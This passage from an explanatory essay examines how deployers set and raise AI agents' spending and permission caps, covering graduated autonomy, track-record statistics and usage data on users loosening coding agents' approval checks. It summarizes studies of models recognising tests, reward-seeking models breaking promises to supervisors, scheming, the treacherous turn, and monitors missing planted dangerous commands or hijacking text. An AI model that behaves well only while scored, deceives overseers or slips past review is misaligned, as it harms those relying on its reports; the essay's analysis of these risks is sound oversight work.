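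Raising an agent's cap is such a decision, so the argument gives a reason to expect caps to rise across an economy even if every deployer would rather they did not. How fast they rise depends on how strong the competitive pressure is, which the passage on firms in *Superintelligence Strategy* does not measure. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* reviews a debate about the paper's separate proposal that countries deter each other from building superintelligent AI by threatening sabotage, which Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) defend in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. That debate does not settle how strong the pressure on firms is either.

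#### Objections

Jedlička objects that the gradual scenarios contain only feedback that makes matters worse. The people in them never organize or fight back. In the past, people have opposed new technologies and sometimes changed their course. On this view, a firm that let its agents act unchecked might face a strike, a boycott or a new law long before it lost control of its own business. Jedlička uses history to show that such reversals are plausible, but this leaves open whether they would come in time.

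*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, which its author presents as rough notes, asks how strong the pressure to compete is compared with people's interest in keeping control. The heads of a few leading AI companies and governments would presumably notice that they were about to lose their power. They are few enough to negotiate, and they deal with each other repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier. The author finds it more plausible that power becomes concentrated in a small group than that everyone loses it, unless the AI systems have goals that conflict with people's. If AI shares people's goals, the author adds, not handing over control could be a grave mistake.

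This objection is less reassuring about ordinary deployers. Thousands of clinics, shops and law firms cannot negotiate their agents' caps with each other, and none of them will lose control of civilization by giving an agent a bigger budget. They would need a government to set a common limit. Patients and suppliers also benefit little if the people at the top of the largest firms keep their power.

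*AI as Normal Technology*, a Knight First Amendment Institute essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, disputes the competition argument most directly. They write that races to cut corners on safety have been common in industries from steamboats to meatpacking. In their account, these races happened because companies could make others bear the consequences of poor safety, and ended when regulation forced the companies to bear them instead. The same change reversed the choice in the two-firm game.

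Narayanan and Kapoor's main example is self-driving cars. Waymo was cautious, had the best safety results and became the market leader. Cruise expanded more aggressively, lost its license and fell behind, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. Narayanan and Kapoor believe safety helped cause Waymo's success, but four companies are a small sample, and regulators who could revoke a license were watching all of them.

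They also give social media as a counterexample. Companies competed to make their feeds rely more on recommendation algorithms, and neither the market nor regulators did much to restrain them. It is much harder to prove that a feed harmed someone than to identify which company's car hit someone. The pressure to raise an agent's caps may therefore be stronger in work where failures are slow or hard to trace, such as subtly biased hiring, than where they are sudden and public.

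The essay predates most of the current use of agents. It reported no rapid adoption of AI in consequential tasks without regulation. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI agents were leading 26% of the research and development at Anthropic by August 2026, up from less than 1% in February.

### Why the last human steps are the most tempting to remove

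Competition puts particular pressure on caps that require a person's approval. Pistillo and colleagues, who work at the AI safety organization Apollo Research, explain this with Amdahl's law, a formula from computer engineering. It gives the overall gain in speed when only part of a process becomes faster. If people do a fraction h of the original work at their usual speed, and agents do the rest ten times faster than people did, the whole process speeds up by a factor of:

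1 / (h + (1 − h)/10)

When people do 20% of the work in this example, they account for 71% of the time it takes, and the process runs 3.6 times as fast as before. Cutting their share to 10% raises the speed to 5.3 times, a gain of 1.7, and cutting it to zero raises the speed to 10 times, a further gain of 4.7. A firm that has already automated most of a job therefore has more to gain from removing the next approval than it had from removing the previous one.

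Pistillo and colleagues quote Anthropic's report that Claude sessions are idle around 80% of the time, waiting for human input. If the company could remove all of that waiting and nothing else changed, sessions would take about a fifth of the time. But people may spend some of the idle time deciding what they want next, and removing an approval step would not shorten that.

The formula describes a single job whose steps run in sequence. A person who supervises ten agents can review one agent's work while the other nine keep working, so the firm may lose little output even if each job waits a while. The formula also measures only speed. If the person catches an error that would take a week to repair, the approval may save more time than it takes. And a dental firm gains little from placing a glove order in one minute instead of ten when the delivery takes three days.

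### Private reasons to hold or lower a cap

Deployers also lose money when their agents fail, even if nobody else is harmed. The eleven-day loop described earlier cost only the team whose agents were stuck in it. An agent that crashes an online shop costs the shop's owner a day's sales. Firms take such losses seriously without being taken to court, and surveys find firms that have tightened their agents' limits.

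These private costs can greatly lower the cap a firm chooses. The firm that pays for a quarter of the harm chose a cap of $1.6 million. If every $1,000 of cap also costs it $500 in wasted spending and outages, its best cap falls to 100/(0.25 + 0.5)², or about $178,000. At that private cost, even a firm that paid for none of the harm to others would stop at $400,000. If cheaper models and better software then cut the private cost to $100 per $1,000 of cap, the firm that pays for a quarter of the harm raises its cap to about $816,000, although the agent is as dangerous to other people as before.

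*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reaches a similar result for approvals. In its conceptual model, a deployer chooses what share of an agent's actions go ahead without review. Each review costs money, and each unreviewed action may cause harm. The harm per action grows as the share rises, because errors spread through unreviewed actions. When the expected harm from an isolated unreviewed action is about a third of the cost of a review, the best choice is to leave 78% of actions unreviewed. When the expected harm is 80% of the cost, the best choice is to leave 8% unreviewed, and when it exceeds the cost, the best choice is to review everything.

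That conclusion depends on the deployer counting all of the harm. Suppose it counts only a quarter, and errors spread at a rate that roughly reproduces the published figures. It then reviews nothing in the case where it should have left 8% of actions unreviewed. In a case where the harm is 20% more than the cost of a review, so every action needs review, it leaves 78% unreviewed.

Reputation can supply some of the missing incentive. Narayanan and Kapoor expect market forces to keep people in charge of most AI, because poorly controlled systems will make too many mistakes to be worth using. Trout's review of the economics suggests this is most likely to work when the people at risk are customers, who can pay less for a product or go elsewhere if they learn it is unsafe. That gives the seller a reason to be careful even without liability. For example, a patient whose records the agent leaks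 can change dentists, if the patient finds out. People outside the transaction can't put the same pressure on the seller. Someone defrauded by criminals using a stolen supplier list was never a customer, and probably never learns which firm's agent leaked it.

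## When a good track record justifies a higher cap

Deployers also raise caps because their agents have done good work. An agent that has placed hundreds of orders without a mistake is probably safer than an untested one. Holding both to the same budget ignores that difference and keeps managers busy with routine approvals.

Firms treat employees similarly. A new buyer may need a signature for any purchase above $500 and, after a few good years, only for purchases above $20,000. The World Economic Forum guide compares taking on an agent with taking on an employee, whose responsibilities widen as trust grows. It adds that an agent has no clear legal status, no moral responsibility and no reputation to protect. A human buyer also has a job to lose, so a firm has to rely more on the track record when the buyer is an agent.

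### Graduated autonomy

Under graduated autonomy, an agent earns wider permissions through reliable work and loses them when its work gets worse. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, describes a detailed version in *Closing the AI agent trust gap with graduated autonomy*. According to AWS, most firms give an agent either full access, which is risky, or read-only access, which leaves most of its abilities unused. The AWS design assigns each agent to one of four tiers based on a score from 0 to 100.

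| Tier | Score | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| Probation | 0–40 | Read and list only |
| Supervised | 41–70 | Also write, with a person approving high-risk actions |
| Trusted | 71–90 | Execute and modify, with anomalies flagged for review |
| Autonomous | 91–100 | Everything, with an audit afterwards |

Every agent starts on probation, however well it did in testing. The software scores the agent's last 50 actions on accuracy (25% of the score), safety (20%), consistency (20%), compliance (20%) and efficiency (15%). To move up a tier, the agent must keep its score above the promotion threshold for all 50 actions. The threshold is five points above the bottom of the next tier, which keeps an agent near a boundary from switching back and forth between tiers.

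An agent is demoted immediately if its safety score drops below a separate minimum, or if the software detects an attempt to hijack it with malicious text. The minimum matters because, with these weights, an agent with zero for safety and full marks for everything else would score 80, enough to count as "trusted".

Several other things affect the score. The software mixes a few invented tasks with known correct answers in with the real ones. If staff reject 30% of the agent's proposed actions, its safety score cannot exceed 70. Whenever the firm changes the agent's instructions or tools, the new version must pass a set of tests, and a single unauthorized action in the adversarial tests blocks its release.

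The World Economic Forum relies more on people than on a score. Besides the signed reviews described earlier, its guide advises firms to start with work in which mistakes do little damage and can be reversed, and to repeat the original tests at set intervals. Firms should also reauthorize the agent after an incident, when it gets a new tool, or if its behavior gradually drifts. Neither document includes results from agents managed under its scheme, so the case for graduated autonomy rests on argument for now.

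### Trusting an agent with one kind of decision

Part of that argument comes from decision theory. In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) ask when someone should let an agent decide on their behalf without being sure what the agent believes or wants. They distinguish the agent's accuracy (how well its beliefs fit the world), its alignment (how closely its goals match those of the person or firm it decides for) and its reach (the range of options and decisions open to it).

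A purchasing agent might judge prices better than the office manager does (good accuracy), give a little too much weight to fast delivery (imperfect alignment), and have time to compare a thousand suppliers (wide reach). Of these three, a cap mainly limits reach.

Herrmann and colleagues use a theorem that Kevin Dorst and others proved in 2021 to show that a firm should be willing to delegate any decision to an agent that shares its goals if and only if it totally trusts the agent. Total trust means that whenever the firm learns that the agent expects some quantity to be at least a certain amount, the firm comes to expect at least that amount too. For example, if the firm learns that the agent expects an order to save at least $200, the firm must come to expect savings of at least $200 as well. This condition is very demanding because it must hold for every quantity and every amount.

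When the agent's goals may differ from the firm's, Herrmann and colleagues prove a stricter condition for letting the agent choose. Whenever the firm would strictly prefer one action to another if it learned exactly what the agent believes and wants, the agent must strictly prefer that action too. The proof assumes that the agent is certain of its own beliefs and goals, and that the available actions can be recombined freely. For any single disagreement, one can then construct a decision that depends only on it, and the firm would do better to make that decision itself.

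Delegating one particular kind of decision requires much less. In one of the paper's examples, a box contains −$400, $25, $100 or $225, each equally likely, and Alice must decide whether to open it and take the result. The average is −$12.50, so on her own she leaves it shut and gets nothing. Bob can rule out one of the wrong amounts before he decides, but to him, unlike Alice, $400 matters only four times as much as $25.

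If Bob shared Alice's values, letting him decide would earn her about $29 on average. With his actual values she gets about $23, because he sometimes opens the box when she would not. His misalignment costs her $6, and she is still better off than she was alone. (The paper adds a $50 fee for Bob and still advises Alice to delegate, but a direct count of the payouts shows that any fee above $23 a decision would leave her worse off.)

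Alice can also do worse by leaving the decision to Bob. In another example, the box holds −$5, $3 or $8. Bob can again rule out one amount, but he either overvalues every outcome by $4 or undervalues it by $3. Alice earns $2 on average by always opening the box herself and about $1.92 by letting Bob decide.

An agent's reach also matters. In another example, Bob has the same beliefs and values as Alice but can also choose from two boxes that contain only gains, which raises the average payoff from $0.67 to $1.90. If the extra boxes had held large losses that he misjudged, his wider reach would have hurt her.

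This supports raising caps for one kind of work at a time. A firm can sensibly let a flawed agent order gloves if it does that well. But a higher cap lets the agent make new decisions, so the firm has to redo the calculation with those decisions included. Promotion to AWS's top tier, where the agent may use every tool, is much closer to handing over everything, and a score for past work only weakly supports that.

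Herrmann and colleagues also consider learning by trial and error, in which a firm delegates some decisions, makes others itself and compares the results. In preliminary simulations, this method settled on the better choice across varied setups. They warn that the method becomes less useful as the stakes rise.

### How much a clean record proves

Suppose an agent fails on a fraction p of its tasks, and each task is independent of the others. The chance that it completes n tasks in a row without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives approximately:

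p = 3/n

If an agent completes n tasks without a failure, the firm can say with 95% confidence that the agent's failure rate is below about 3/n. If the true rate were higher, the agent would have had less than a 5% chance of succeeding at all n tasks.

After 300 tasks without a failure, the failure rate is below about 1%. If the agent can spend at most $100 on each task, and a failure wastes at most that much, the expected loss is below about $1 a task. If the firm raises the cap to $10,000, the failure rate is still below about 1%, but a failure can waste a hundred times as much, so the same record shows only that the expected loss is below about $100 a task.

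| Cap per task | Expected loss after 300 clean tasks | Clean tasks needed for an expected loss below $1 |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | below $1 | 300 |
| $1,000 | below $10 | 3,000 |
| $10,000 | below $100 | 30,000 |

An agent that places ten orders a day completes 300 in a month. It needs more than eight years to complete 30,000.

A firm could turn this into a rule for setting the cap. If it wants the expected loss to stay below $1 a task, the cap in dollars can be at most n/3. At ten orders a day, the cap then rises by a steady $1,200 or so a year, instead of compounding as in the earlier example. The rule would give the firm a kind of bound on the average loss per task, but it would not bound losses in the worst month, because the cap can still grow without limit.

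A supporter of higher caps can fairly call the $1 target arbitrary. If a $10,000 purchase saves the firm $300 on average, an expected loss of $100 is worth accepting. Many failures also waste much less than the whole cap. If the typical failure wastes a tenth of it, every expected loss in the table is ten times smaller. A software vendor can also pool records across clinics. A thousand clinics placing ten orders a day each would produce 30,000 orders in three days. Finally, 3/n is only the highest failure rate that fits the record comfortably, so the true rate may be far lower.

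These are good reasons for a firm to raise a cap before the eight years are up, but they are less reassuring to others who might bear the loss. A firm that pays for a quarter of the harm will count an expected loss of $100 as $25.

Short records are the bigger worry. A clean run of 50 actions, the length of AWS's scoring window, shows only that the failure rate is below about 6%. An agent that fails one action in twenty has only an 8% chance of getting through any particular 50 without a failure, but about a 99% chance of a clean run of 50 somewhere in its first 1,000. A firm that promoted agents after any such run would almost certainly promote this one. AWS uses a weighted score instead of a simple count of failures, but any short moving window gives an agent many chances to pass by luck.

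The remedy is to count the whole record, including failures. One failure need not mean restarting the count. With one failure in 300 tasks, the upper 95% confidence limit on the failure rate is about 1.6%, compared with 1% if there were none.

### When the record stops being a guide

The arithmetic also holds only if reviewers notice every failure. If they catch only half, 300 tasks with no detected failures support a failure rate below 2%, not 1%. The World Economic Forum warns that reviewers get tired, defer to the agent and may lack the expertise to judge its work. It recommends occasionally testing reviewers with cases whose correct answer is already known.

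#### A higher cap brings different tasks

Three hundred glove orders are weak evidence that the dental firm's agent can handle a cap of $10,000 an order. With a $100 cap, it buys gloves and masks from a few familiar sellers. A $10,000 cap would let it buy sterilizers, which involve warranties, installation and salespeople who negotiate, and would make it a more attractive target for fraud.

If only ten of the 300 orders were for equipment, the agent's record on equipment is only ten tasks long, and ten tasks without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to 26%. Herrmann and colleagues argue more generally that an agent with more reach meets different problems, including some that the person who delegated to it would never have faced.

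#### Failures can come together

Suppose the 300 orders went out in 30 batches of ten, and anything that spoils one order in a batch, such as an outdated price list, spoils all ten. The firm then has only 30 independent observations, and the failure rate could be almost 10%.

A track record also becomes less relevant when the agent changes, because a different version did the earlier tasks. AWS notes that the same agent can be accurate on Monday and make things up on Tuesday, after someone edits its instructions or updates the model.

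The World Economic Forum points out that many of a firm's agents may run on the same model, so a single weakness can also affect all of them at once. If a hundred agents each have a cap of $10,000 and the same malicious invoice fools every one, the firm could lose up to $1 million. Even an accurate estimate of the average loss per task would not show that the firm could lose this much in a day.

#### Good conduct may depend on the cap

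The 3/n rule treats the agent's failure rate as fixed. But an agent might behave well because someone is watching, or because good behavior brings it more resources. Nick Bostrom called the extreme case the treacherous turn. A weak AI system cooperates, including in tests, because it would lose if it did anything else. It plans to stop cooperating once it is strong enough to get its way, and it does so without warning.

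A long record weeds out careless agents, but no record is long enough to rule out a patient agent of this kind. Suppose a firm thinks there is one chance in a thousand that its agent is of this kind, and that otherwise it is honest and competent. Either agent would produce 300 clean orders, or 30,000, so after seeing them the firm should still think the chance is one in a thousand.

An agent's record can mislead even if the agent has no secret plan. Developers train models partly by reinforcement learning. A program called a grader scores the model's outputs, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. A model might learn to do the job well, or it might learn to do whatever seems likely to get a high score. The two look identical as long as the grader gives high scores for doing the job well.

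### What the evidence on tests and graders shows

Models are fairly good at telling tests from real use. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, gave 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked questions such as whether a conversation was an evaluation. For a randomly chosen pair, one from each group, the weakest models rated the test as more test-like 76% of the time and the strongest 89%, compared with 50% for guessing. The newest model from each of the three companies with closed models beat its predecessors, so models released since may well be better still.

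The study measured what models can do when asked, but not whether they reason about being tested unprompted or act on their conclusions. Some earlier work that Li and colleagues review comes closer to measuring this. In 2025, Apollo Research saw Claude 3.7 Sonnet reason about being in an evaluation in up to a third of the runs in which it schemed. Other researchers strengthened or suppressed the internal patterns that correspond to a model's awareness of a test, and its behavior on safety tests changed.

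For a deployer, this makes pre-release tests and the invented tasks that AWS mixes in with real ones weaker evidence. A record of real orders is less affected because those orders are not tests. The same skill might help an agent work out which orders a person will check, but Li and colleagues did not study that.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, provides evidence about graders. The researchers took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different points in one reinforcement learning run and trained two copies of each version on invented documents, such as news articles and memos. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences.

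Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, and was given a programming task it could not finish without that tool. A copy from late in training broke the promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For a version from early in training, the figures were 40% and 24%. The late version's honesty depended much more on what it believed the grader rewarded. The same pattern appeared in a second test, in which the model was under pressure to falsify a report.

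The experiments also included preferences with no moral content, such as single or double quotation marks in code. On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, the models sided with the grader against users and developers more strongly as training went on. Their choices changed comparatively little when the documents set two other parties against each other, such as users and OpenAI's leadership.

These results come from conditions quite different from those of a purchasing agent at work. The versions of o3 had no safety training, which models normally get before release. They came from a single training run, and were tested mostly on short programming tasks. Højmark and colleagues also acknowledge that training on the invented documents may have changed the models in unintended ways. The study shows that reinforcement learning can produce a model that behaves well because it expects a grader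 to reward good behavior, but not how many agents in use are like that.

If a deployed agent were like that, graduated autonomy would suit it badly. The score that decides an agent's tier is a kind of grader, so the agent could behave perfectly while the score counted, and the firm would learn little about how it would behave once it believed nobody was scoring it. AWS's top tier comes somewhat closer to that situation, because people review actions only afterwards.

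OpenAI and Apollo Research have also looked for scheming, in which a model pretends to share its developers' goals while pursuing others. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) reports behavior consistent with scheming in controlled tests of several leading models and describes an early method for reducing it. How much such a result should worry a deployer depends on whether a similar situation could plausibly arise in real use and whether the model acts the same way outside the test, as Anthropic notes about its own audits.

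Three Google DeepMind researchers, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), take a middle position in *Intelligent AI Delegation*. They write that most current agents arguably have no hidden agenda, but they also cite experiments in which models tailored their behavior to tests. For a dental firm setting an agent's budget for gloves, ordinary mistakes are probably still a larger risk than a treacherous turn. That second risk matters more as the cap rises, because a patient agent with a hidden agenda would behave well until the cap was high enough to be worth misusing.

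### What the safeguards repair

To account for the change in tasks, the firm can test the agent at the higher level before raising the cap. The dental firm can let its agent prepare equipment orders of up to $10,000 while the office manager approves each one. After 300 good proposals, the firm has a record for equipment orders instead of glove orders, without having raised the cap on what the agent can spend alone. The agent can practice faster in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the firm's systems, though the World Economic Forum acknowledges that no sandbox reproduces all the complexity of real use. Neither method shows how the agent behaves when it believes nobody is checking.

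A firm can check a random sample of ordinary orders after the agent has placed them. These are real orders, so they contain no signs of a test for the agent to recognize. Only checked orders count toward the record, so if the firm checks one in ten, the agent must place about 3,000 orders to build a record of 300.

AWS and the World Economic Forum both require new tests after every change of model or instructions. These tests address the risk that a change makes a previously reliable agent unreliable, but not the risk of a weakness that every agent shares. A limit on the combined spending of all the firm's agents would help with the second risk, because it holds even if they all fail at the same time.

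Demotion rules and reversible increases limit what the firm can lose by trusting a misleading track record, but they don't make the record more reliable. How much they limit the loss depends on how quickly the firm notices a failure. At $10,000 an order, a firm that takes 20 bad orders to notice can lose $200,000, whether the cause was bad luck, a faulty update or a treacherous turn.

Demoting an agent after a failure is also no substitute for a reliable record when the first failure is a disaster. Tomašev and colleagues want tighter limits on tasks that cannot be undone, such as executing a trade, deleting a database or sending an email outside the firm. The AWS design records the state of a system before the agent acts, so that staff can restore it. Staff can recover an overwritten stock list this way, but not a payment to a fraudster who has emptied the account.

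A designer can also try to give the agent an incentive to ask for supervision when it needs it. In *The Oversight Game*, Overman and Bayati (2025) model an agent that chooses at each step whether to act or ask, while a person chooses whether to trust it or step in. They prove that, under certain conditions, if acting more independently benefits the agent, it cannot harm the person. The most important condition is that both sides' payoffs depend on a shared quantity, so that each side can gain from its own choices only by increasing that quantity. The proof also assumes that asking lowers the agent's payoff.

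In a simulation, an agent had to cross a grid with patches of lava that it had not encountered in its original training. It learned to ask for help near the lava, and the simulated person learned to step in there and leave the agent alone elsewhere. The person knew nothing about the goal and picked safe moves at random, but the agent still reached its destination without touching the lava.

This addresses one of Overman and Bayati's starting concerns, that people will come to trust an agent more than it deserves. But the person in their model cannot overrule an agent that chooses to act, so safety depends on the agent asking first. If the agent's real goals differ from the payoffs in the model, the guarantee no longer applies.

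### The deployer sets the pass mark

A firm that raises caps only on evidence can still raise them fast, because it usually decides how much evidence is enough. In the AWS design, the deployer can edit the weights and the boundaries between tiers, and AWS offers its own figures as a starting template. The World Economic Forum leaves the thresholds to the adopting firm, working with engineers and subject experts. The person who signs off on the risk generally works for the firm too.

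A firm can report that its agent passed whichever maximum failure rate it chooses, but the choice greatly changes how many tasks the test requires. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1%, the firm needs 300 tasks without a failure. For a failure rate below 5%, it needs only about 60, which the dental firm's agent completes in six days.

Any pressure on a deployer to raise a cap can lead it to lower the pass mark instead. Putting the thresholds in writing from the start, as the World Economic Forum wants, at least makes a later change visible to anyone who can see the file, though customers and suppliers usually cannot.

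## Usage records and an experiment on how users loosen a coding agent's limits

Programmers began using AI agents in large numbers before most other workers did, and the companies that make coding agents have records of what customers do with limits they are free to change. The person who changes a limit is often an employee working alone, so a firm's cap can rise without the firm deciding to raise it.

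### What changes as users gain experience

In February 2026, Anthropic published a study of millions of interactions with its models. In Claude Code, the company can follow a whole session. For agents that other firms built on its models, it sees only separate actions, so it had Claude estimate how risky each action was and whether a person was involved.

In Claude Code, people with fewer than 50 sessions behind them used full auto-approve about 20% of the time. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Interruptions rose as well. New users stopped the agent in the middle of its work in 5% of turns, and experienced users in about 9%. (A turn is everything the agent does between receiving a message and stopping.)

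Part of the rise may reflect who kept using the product. The data cover people who signed up after September 19, 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions by the time of publication had averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have favored auto-approve from the start. Anthropic adds that Claude Code required approval for each action by default at the time, so some users may have been changing the settings to suit existing preferences rather than gradually learning to trust the product.

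The longest turns also got longer. Anthropic tracked the 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds. It rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then declined somewhat after mid-January. Anthropic guesses that it declined because a rush of new users changed the mix of turns and because people returned from holiday hobby projects to narrower tasks at work. The median turn stayed at around 45 seconds throughout, so the growth in the longest turns is weak evidence about ordinary use.

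Among Anthropic's own staff, average human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025. Over the same months, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, with Claude judging both the difficulty and the success. Anthropic concludes that there is a "deployment overhang", meaning that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. It also cites an estimate by METR, which tests AI models, that Claude Opus 4.5 has a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a person nearly five hours. But a firm whose agent fails half the time still needs someone to check the work.

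### Less oversight or a different kind

These figures could mean that oversight is eroding, as in Hendrycks's story of companies that gradually stop checking an AI's work. Anthropic prefers to read them as a change in how users oversee the agent. New users approve each action before it happens, so they rarely need to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent run, watch it and step in when something goes wrong. On this view, requiring a person to approve every action would slow people down without necessarily making anyone safer.

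The rise in interruptions supports Anthropic's reading, since a user who had stopped paying attention would have no reason to interrupt more. The reasons users interrupted support it less well. Claude sorted a sample of 500,000 interruptions by reason, and the largest group, 32%, supplied missing technical context or a correction. Another 17% came from users who found the agent slow, stuck or excessive. Other users had enough help to continue alone, wanted to take the next step themselves or had changed their minds about the task. Some of the corrections may have stopped the agent from doing something dangerous, but preventing damage was not among the common reasons.

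Watching is also no help against harm that is over before a person can react, such as a command that deletes a database.

For other firms' agents, people were involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. The true figures are probably lower, because Claude sometimes detected human involvement where there was none. Anthropic found that only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible, but that is still about 8,000 in a sample of nearly a million.

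Researchers outside the company have since assembled almost 18,000 sessions from open-source programmers who agreed to publish their logs (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026, *SWE-chat*). About 69% of the sessions came from Claude Code. The programmers interrupted Claude Code in 3.5% to 5.2% of turns, depending on how much of the code the agent wrote, and the rate was stable over time. The overall rate could be stable even if each person interrupts more with experience, as long as enough new users keep arriving.

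Much more often, the programmers objected after the agent had finished. They corrected it, rejected its work or reported a failure after about 46% of prompts. The share of sessions in which the agent wrote practically all of the code rose from under 20% in February 2026 to over 50% in recent months. Baumann and colleagues conclude that agents' autonomy is growing faster than human oversight of them.

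Objecting afterwards works for code because a programmer can discard a bad change before anyone uses it. But some mistakes get through. In one automated scan, sessions in which the agent wrote nearly all the code introduced 0.47 security flaws per 1,000 lines, compared with 0.12 when people wrote all of it. The sample leans toward early adopters, and about 16% comes from the company that makes the logging tool, so the rates may differ inside large firms.

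### What users allow in advance

Anthropic reported in August 2026 that users approved 97% of Claude Code's permission requests but rejected 39% of the work plans it presented. The high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless, since most requests are for harmless commands. They evidently do say no when they have something substantial to read, such as a plan.

If the agent asks for approval five times in a turn, and each request has an independent 3% chance of refusal, about 14% of turns contain at least one refusal. A user who switches to auto-approve no longer makes any of these refusals. A rise in interruptions from 5% to 9% of turns would make up for fewer than a third of the turns that would have had a refusal.

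As of June 2026, 49.5% of people who actively used Claude Code from the command line had also written at least one rule that lets certain commands run without the requests appearing, and the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Anthropic reports that 5% allow any command and another 43% allow any program in a language such as Python, which in practice permits almost as much. It is unclear whether those are shares of all active users or only of those with rules. Like the dental firm's $8,000 limit, a saved rule stays until somebody deletes it, so the share of users with a rule can keep rising even if people write few new ones.

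Some users had gone further, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed altogether. At some point, 62% of users had either used that mode or told the program not to ask again about a command.

OpenAI found similar habits among users of Codex, its coding agent. Codex normally works inside a sandbox and asks permission before doing anything outside it. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, report that the constant requests led some users to turn the restrictions off. In OpenAI's internal traffic, a sizable minority of users allowed every command beginning with "python". One user's settings always allowed Codex to start a second copy of itself with the checks disabled. An approval requirement that annoys users can therefore leave an agent less restricted than a milder requirement would.

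### An experiment with planted commands

A person who approves nearly everything might still catch the rare dangerous request. To test this, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for what the testers thought was a coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran. Anthropic then gave the same commands to auto mode, in which a second model reviews the agent's actions.

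The testers stopped 143 of the commands (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic also reports how often testers and auto mode disagreed, which is enough to fill in the rest of the table.

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If both had reviewed every command, and either could have stopped it, they would have caught 943, only six more than auto mode caught alone. Both would have missed another 110.

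Testers caught about 17% of the commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that came after at least 50 other requests. Auto mode's rate did not change with session length. Fatigue is the obvious explanation for the decline, but a tester who has approved 50 harmless requests also has some reason to expect the next one to be harmless. If the vendor did not randomize when the commands appeared, the late group may also contain more testers who click through requests quickly. Even early in a session, testers missed about five commands in six, so showing them fewer requests would not by itself have made them reliable.

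The sample is large enough that chance matters little, but the experiment doesn't show how people behave when they bear the risk themselves. The testers worked in an environment set up for the study, not on their own code, and had no database or customers to lose. They knew that someone was evaluating them, though not for what. A programmer with a live product might read the agent's requests more carefully, or less carefully after months of approving them every day.

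The planted commands were also clearly dangerous, unlike many real ones. A deletion may be a disaster or routine housekeeping depending on what the user wanted, which the owner of the code knows but a second model has to infer. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an earlier engineering post, describes a test on 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped its instructions. The second model missed 17% of them. When it missed one, it had usually recognized the danger but mistaken something the user had said for permission. For instance, a request to "clean up" a proposed change does not authorize the agent to overwrite the project's history.

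The same post calls the switch to auto mode "arguably a regression" for someone who reviews every action carefully, but few of the testers did. Their results suggest that for many users, the approval requirement did little in practice to limit the agent, and that much of the oversight was already gone before anyone changed a setting.

Auto mode does not seem to score well simply by blocking too much. In a test on 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff, it wrongly blocked 0.4%.

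### A new default

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026), auto mode began as a preview in March 2026 and became available to everyone on July 10. The change of default described earlier followed on August 14. In the February study, even people with 750 sessions of experience went without manual approval less than half the time. New users now start without manual approval, though a second model checks the agent's actions.

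The change loosened limits for users who had read every request, but tightened them for users with very broad rules, such as permission to run anything in Python. Auto mode ignores those rules because they would let commands skip the second model. The change may not have affected the most permissive users, because people who had set their own default kept it, including any who had chosen to bypass the checks. Anthropic said only that some users might see a one-time question about switching.

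Anthropic reports that auto mode also reduces harm in real use. It had a model grade the damage in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to share data. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, compared with 2.4% of auto mode sessions.

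Those percentages are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. Suppose the safety systems flag 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions. Serious harm would then occur in 0.063% of all manual sessions and 0.072% of all auto mode sessions, and the advantage would disappear. Users also chose their own mode, and those who chose auto mode may have been doing different work. The comparison is encouraging, but the experiment is better evidence that the second model catches more than people do.

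The total harm also depends on how much the agent attempts. In the experiment, 910 dangerous commands got past the testers and 116 got past auto mode, so an agent in auto mode would have to attempt about eight times as many dangerous commands to do as much damage as one supervised by people like the testers. There is no sign of an increase that large in Anthropic's figures. But if a user would have caught 95% of the commands by hand, switching to auto mode would more than double the damage even if the agent attempted no more than before.

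None of this amounts to an impact bound, because a person may click without reading and the model misses one dangerous command in nine. Trębacz and colleagues, whose Auto-review is a similar system, write that they do not expect such systems ever to give firm guarantees. Testers found ways to mislead Auto-review, and it does not review what the agent does inside the sandbox.

The programmer Willison (2026) accepts that people cannot usefully approve every step, but wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's results. In one of the tests behind them, the outside firm Trajectory Labs, working for Anthropic, tried to hijack the newest Claude models with malicious text. It ran 72 scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded in auto mode. Without auto mode, the attacks succeeded 0.09% of the time on average, so most of the resistance came from the models. Willison doubts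 that any automated reviewer would catch a malicious software package that the agent installs as an ordinary part of its work, and prefers a cap on access that keeps agents away from data and tools that could do harm.

#### From code to other work

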